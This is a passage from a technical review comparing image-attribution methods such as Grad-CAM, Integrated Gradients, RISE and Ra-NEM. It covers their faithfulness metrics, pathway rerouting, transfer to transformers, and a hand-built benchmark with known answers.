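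In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimise the insertion and deletion metrics directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels from the classifier's hidden activations instead of the image. At each training step, it picks a random $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, replaces the others with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to keep the original class probable. After training, it needs no gradients and takes 0.004 seconds per image.

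The scores below are insertion minus deletion, averaged over three convolutional networks and one vision transformer.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 |
| IG | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM did best on three of the networks but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that methods that produce smooth maps suit VGG16 and ResNet50 better than ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, because the latter two process images in patches.

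Grad-CAM++ beat IG by only 0.016 in Møller and colleagues' study, while Zhang and McMillan's scores give it a lead of 0.32 on ResNet50 by the same measure. The two studies used partly different networks, and Møller and colleagues restored pixels to a blurred image instead of a black one, so we can't say how much each difference contributed. Both set-ups are reasonable, but one lead is a twentieth of the other, so the lead is weak evidence about the effect of the layer.

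Møller and colleagues also changed the replacement on ConvNeXt. Ra-NEM scored 0.466 with zeros and 0.261 with blur, but stayed ahead of RISE and IG throughout. This doesn't contradict Picard and colleagues, who compared many more methods, some with much closer scores.

### The right output by another route

Pixels selected by directly optimising the insertion score can produce the right class through hidden features that played no part in the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. To show it, they built an optimiser that searches for the best mask at five levels, from a tenth to nine tenths of the image replaced, with each smaller selection contained in the next larger one.

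Its insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.849, against 0.566 for the best existing method they compared, but its maps were fragmented patches. They then gave the optimiser an all-black image and a target class. It succeeded for 97.1 per cent of target classes on ResNet50, 94.7 per cent on VGG16 and 99.5 per cent on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the optimiser must have created the patterns that drove the prediction.

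A second check tests whether a map's insertion score depends on the features behind the original prediction. On the intact image, Zhang and McMillan switched off channels of the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They kept those channels off throughout the insertion test and measured $\rho$, the share of the original score that remained. If a map scores 0.8 with the channels on and 0.64 with them off, $\rho$ is 0.8, and most of its score doesn't depend on those features.

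| Method | $\rho$ on VGG16 | $\rho$ on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimiser | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| IIA | 0.374 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.357 | 0.382 |

Switching off the same number of random channels left almost the whole score in place, so the low values for the ordinary methods are due to the particular channels switched off. Rerouting is therefore mainly a danger for methods that optimise the test. The check is not special evidence for hidden-layer attribution, since RISE, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs, had the lowest ratio of the standard methods on both networks.

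Their remedy assigns the final scores to pixels and uses the hidden layers only to keep the search close to the original computation. During the backward pass, it sets a gradient entry to zero whenever the update would push the corresponding activation further from its value on the intact image. If a unit was 2 on the intact image and is now 3, the optimiser may lower it but not raise it. With this constraint, the black-image success rate fell to 0.1 per cent or less on every network tested. On ResNet50, $\rho$ fell to 0.422, and the insertion score of 0.590 was still slightly above Grad-CAM's.

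The check is limited because Zhang and McMillan set no threshold for how much rerouting makes a map unfaithful, and because switching channels off can itself produce unnatural states. On DeiT-Small, a version that masks image patches instead of channels didn't separate the unconstrained optimiser (0.453) from AttnLRP (0.467). Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM's maps change when they randomise the classifier's weights, but this doesn't test whether the maps follow the original route.

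### From convolutional networks to transformers

The evidence for late layers comes mostly from convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention, with the same 1,000 images. They ranked the methods on each network by the pointing game. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT replaces the softmax in attention with a linear formula that needs less computation.

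Grad-CAM's hit rate fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the 0.61 that a random point would achieve. On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, the rate was 1.00. But the boxes in this pointing game were large and central, so Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores about 0.18 on this measure.

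| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

On this measure, Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B becomes 0.51. VarGrad, which works at the input, equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM keeps a clear lead on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, but falls behind every input-level method in the table on both versions of EfficientViT.

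Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which lets every position in the last feature map draw on the whole image. They found that activations in that map varied about half as much between positions as in Swin-B. Global mixing can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM did well on ViT-B/16, which also mixes information across the whole image in every layer.

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice. Nishankar and colleagues used the usual layer for each network without searching for a better one, so an earlier layer of EfficientViT might have worked. They also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. This counts evidence against the class as evidence for it, which can hurt gradient × input but can't affect Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size may also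 explain some of the differences.

Their results provide even less evidence about faithfulness. One test altered random sets of pixels and correlated the change in output with the attributions. Every average correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085, while correlations for individual images typically varied by about 0.23 around the average. A statistical test found no reliable difference between the methods, so the study supports conclusions only about localisation.

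### Networks with a known answer

A surprising attribution in a trained network may come from an error in the attribution method or from something unusual the network learned. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by setting the weights by hand. Its 14 networks each detect one chemical pattern in molecules by passing messages between neighbouring atoms. They made no mistakes on millions of molecules, so an attribution should rank the atoms of the pattern above all the others.

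IG did best of the seven methods tested. It ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 patterns with one way of combining the atoms' final values into an output, but for only one pattern with the other, which takes a maximum over atoms. It failed on about 15 per cent of the molecules for one pattern. For another, it gave a carbon atom outside the pattern more credit than some atoms inside it, although that carbon had no effect on the prediction.

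A function with two inputs that are always 0 or 1 shows how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(1,\ \text{ReLU}(4x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big).$$

The output equals $x_1$ for all four possible inputs, so $x_2$ never affects it. But IG integrates gradients along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which passes through values that no real input has. The output rises only between $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, where the gradient is $(4, 1)$, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 0.8 and $x_2$ a score of 0.2. If we drop $x_2$ from the formula, the output stays the same for every real input, but IG gives scores of 1 and 0.

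Matuszek and colleagues did the equivalent with one of their networks by adding redundant messages between atoms. Its predictions for real molecules didn't change, but IG spread credit over atoms outside the pattern. IG is guaranteed to give two networks the same attributions only if they agree on all inputs, including the unreal ones along the path.

If $h$ is the output of the ReLU in the example, hidden-layer IG correctly gives $h$ all the credit, but it doesn't show how to divide that credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$. WOMBAT doesn't test hidden-layer IG, but it includes PGExplainer, which learns to score each bond from the final hidden states of the two atoms it joins. PGExplainer mostly did no better than chance. Matuszek and colleagues attribute this partly to atoms that belong to the pattern but have a final state of zero because their information has already moved to a neighbour. This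 is the same problem as "not good" in language models, but here we know exactly how the network works.

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to declare one method better than another. The benchmark shows that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

### Choosing the layer

The evidence for using a single late layer is clearest for image classifiers that keep the image's layout, when the goal is to find which object or region the upper layers relied on. In ResNets, gradient × activation at the late layer also includes bias contributions that are missing at the input. If an image contains more than one similar object, a method that keeps the gradient at each position is safer than Grad-CAM.

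Attribution at the input is better for checking whether a particular pixel or region could have influenced the output. It is also better for architectures such as EfficientViT, where positions in the last feature map correspond only weakly to positions in the image. For VGG networks, a smoothed IG map at the input locates objects as well as the late layer does and still covers the whole network. At least for IG, deletion scores are also better at the input. In language models, scores from hidden layers beyond the first few don't correspond to single words, and their advantage over IG at the input was small or depended on the dataset, so a modified backward pass to the input is usually better.

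The evidence for using several layers is narrower. It comes mainly from modest gains by gradient × activation in Rebuffi and colleagues' pointing game and by DIX on insertion and deletion. In Zhang and McMillan's independent comparison, IIA was slightly worse than Grad-CAM on insertion for both VGG16 and ResNet50, and slightly better on deletion only for ResNet50.

None of these studies applies the same method at every layer, smooths all the maps to the same resolution and then scores them on a network with a known answer. Rao and colleagues come closest, but they know only which images could not have mattered. There is therefore good evidence that late layers locate objects better in convolutional networks, but the evidence that they describe the network's reasons better still comes from tests whose results are affected by smoothness, replacement values and unfamiliar images.
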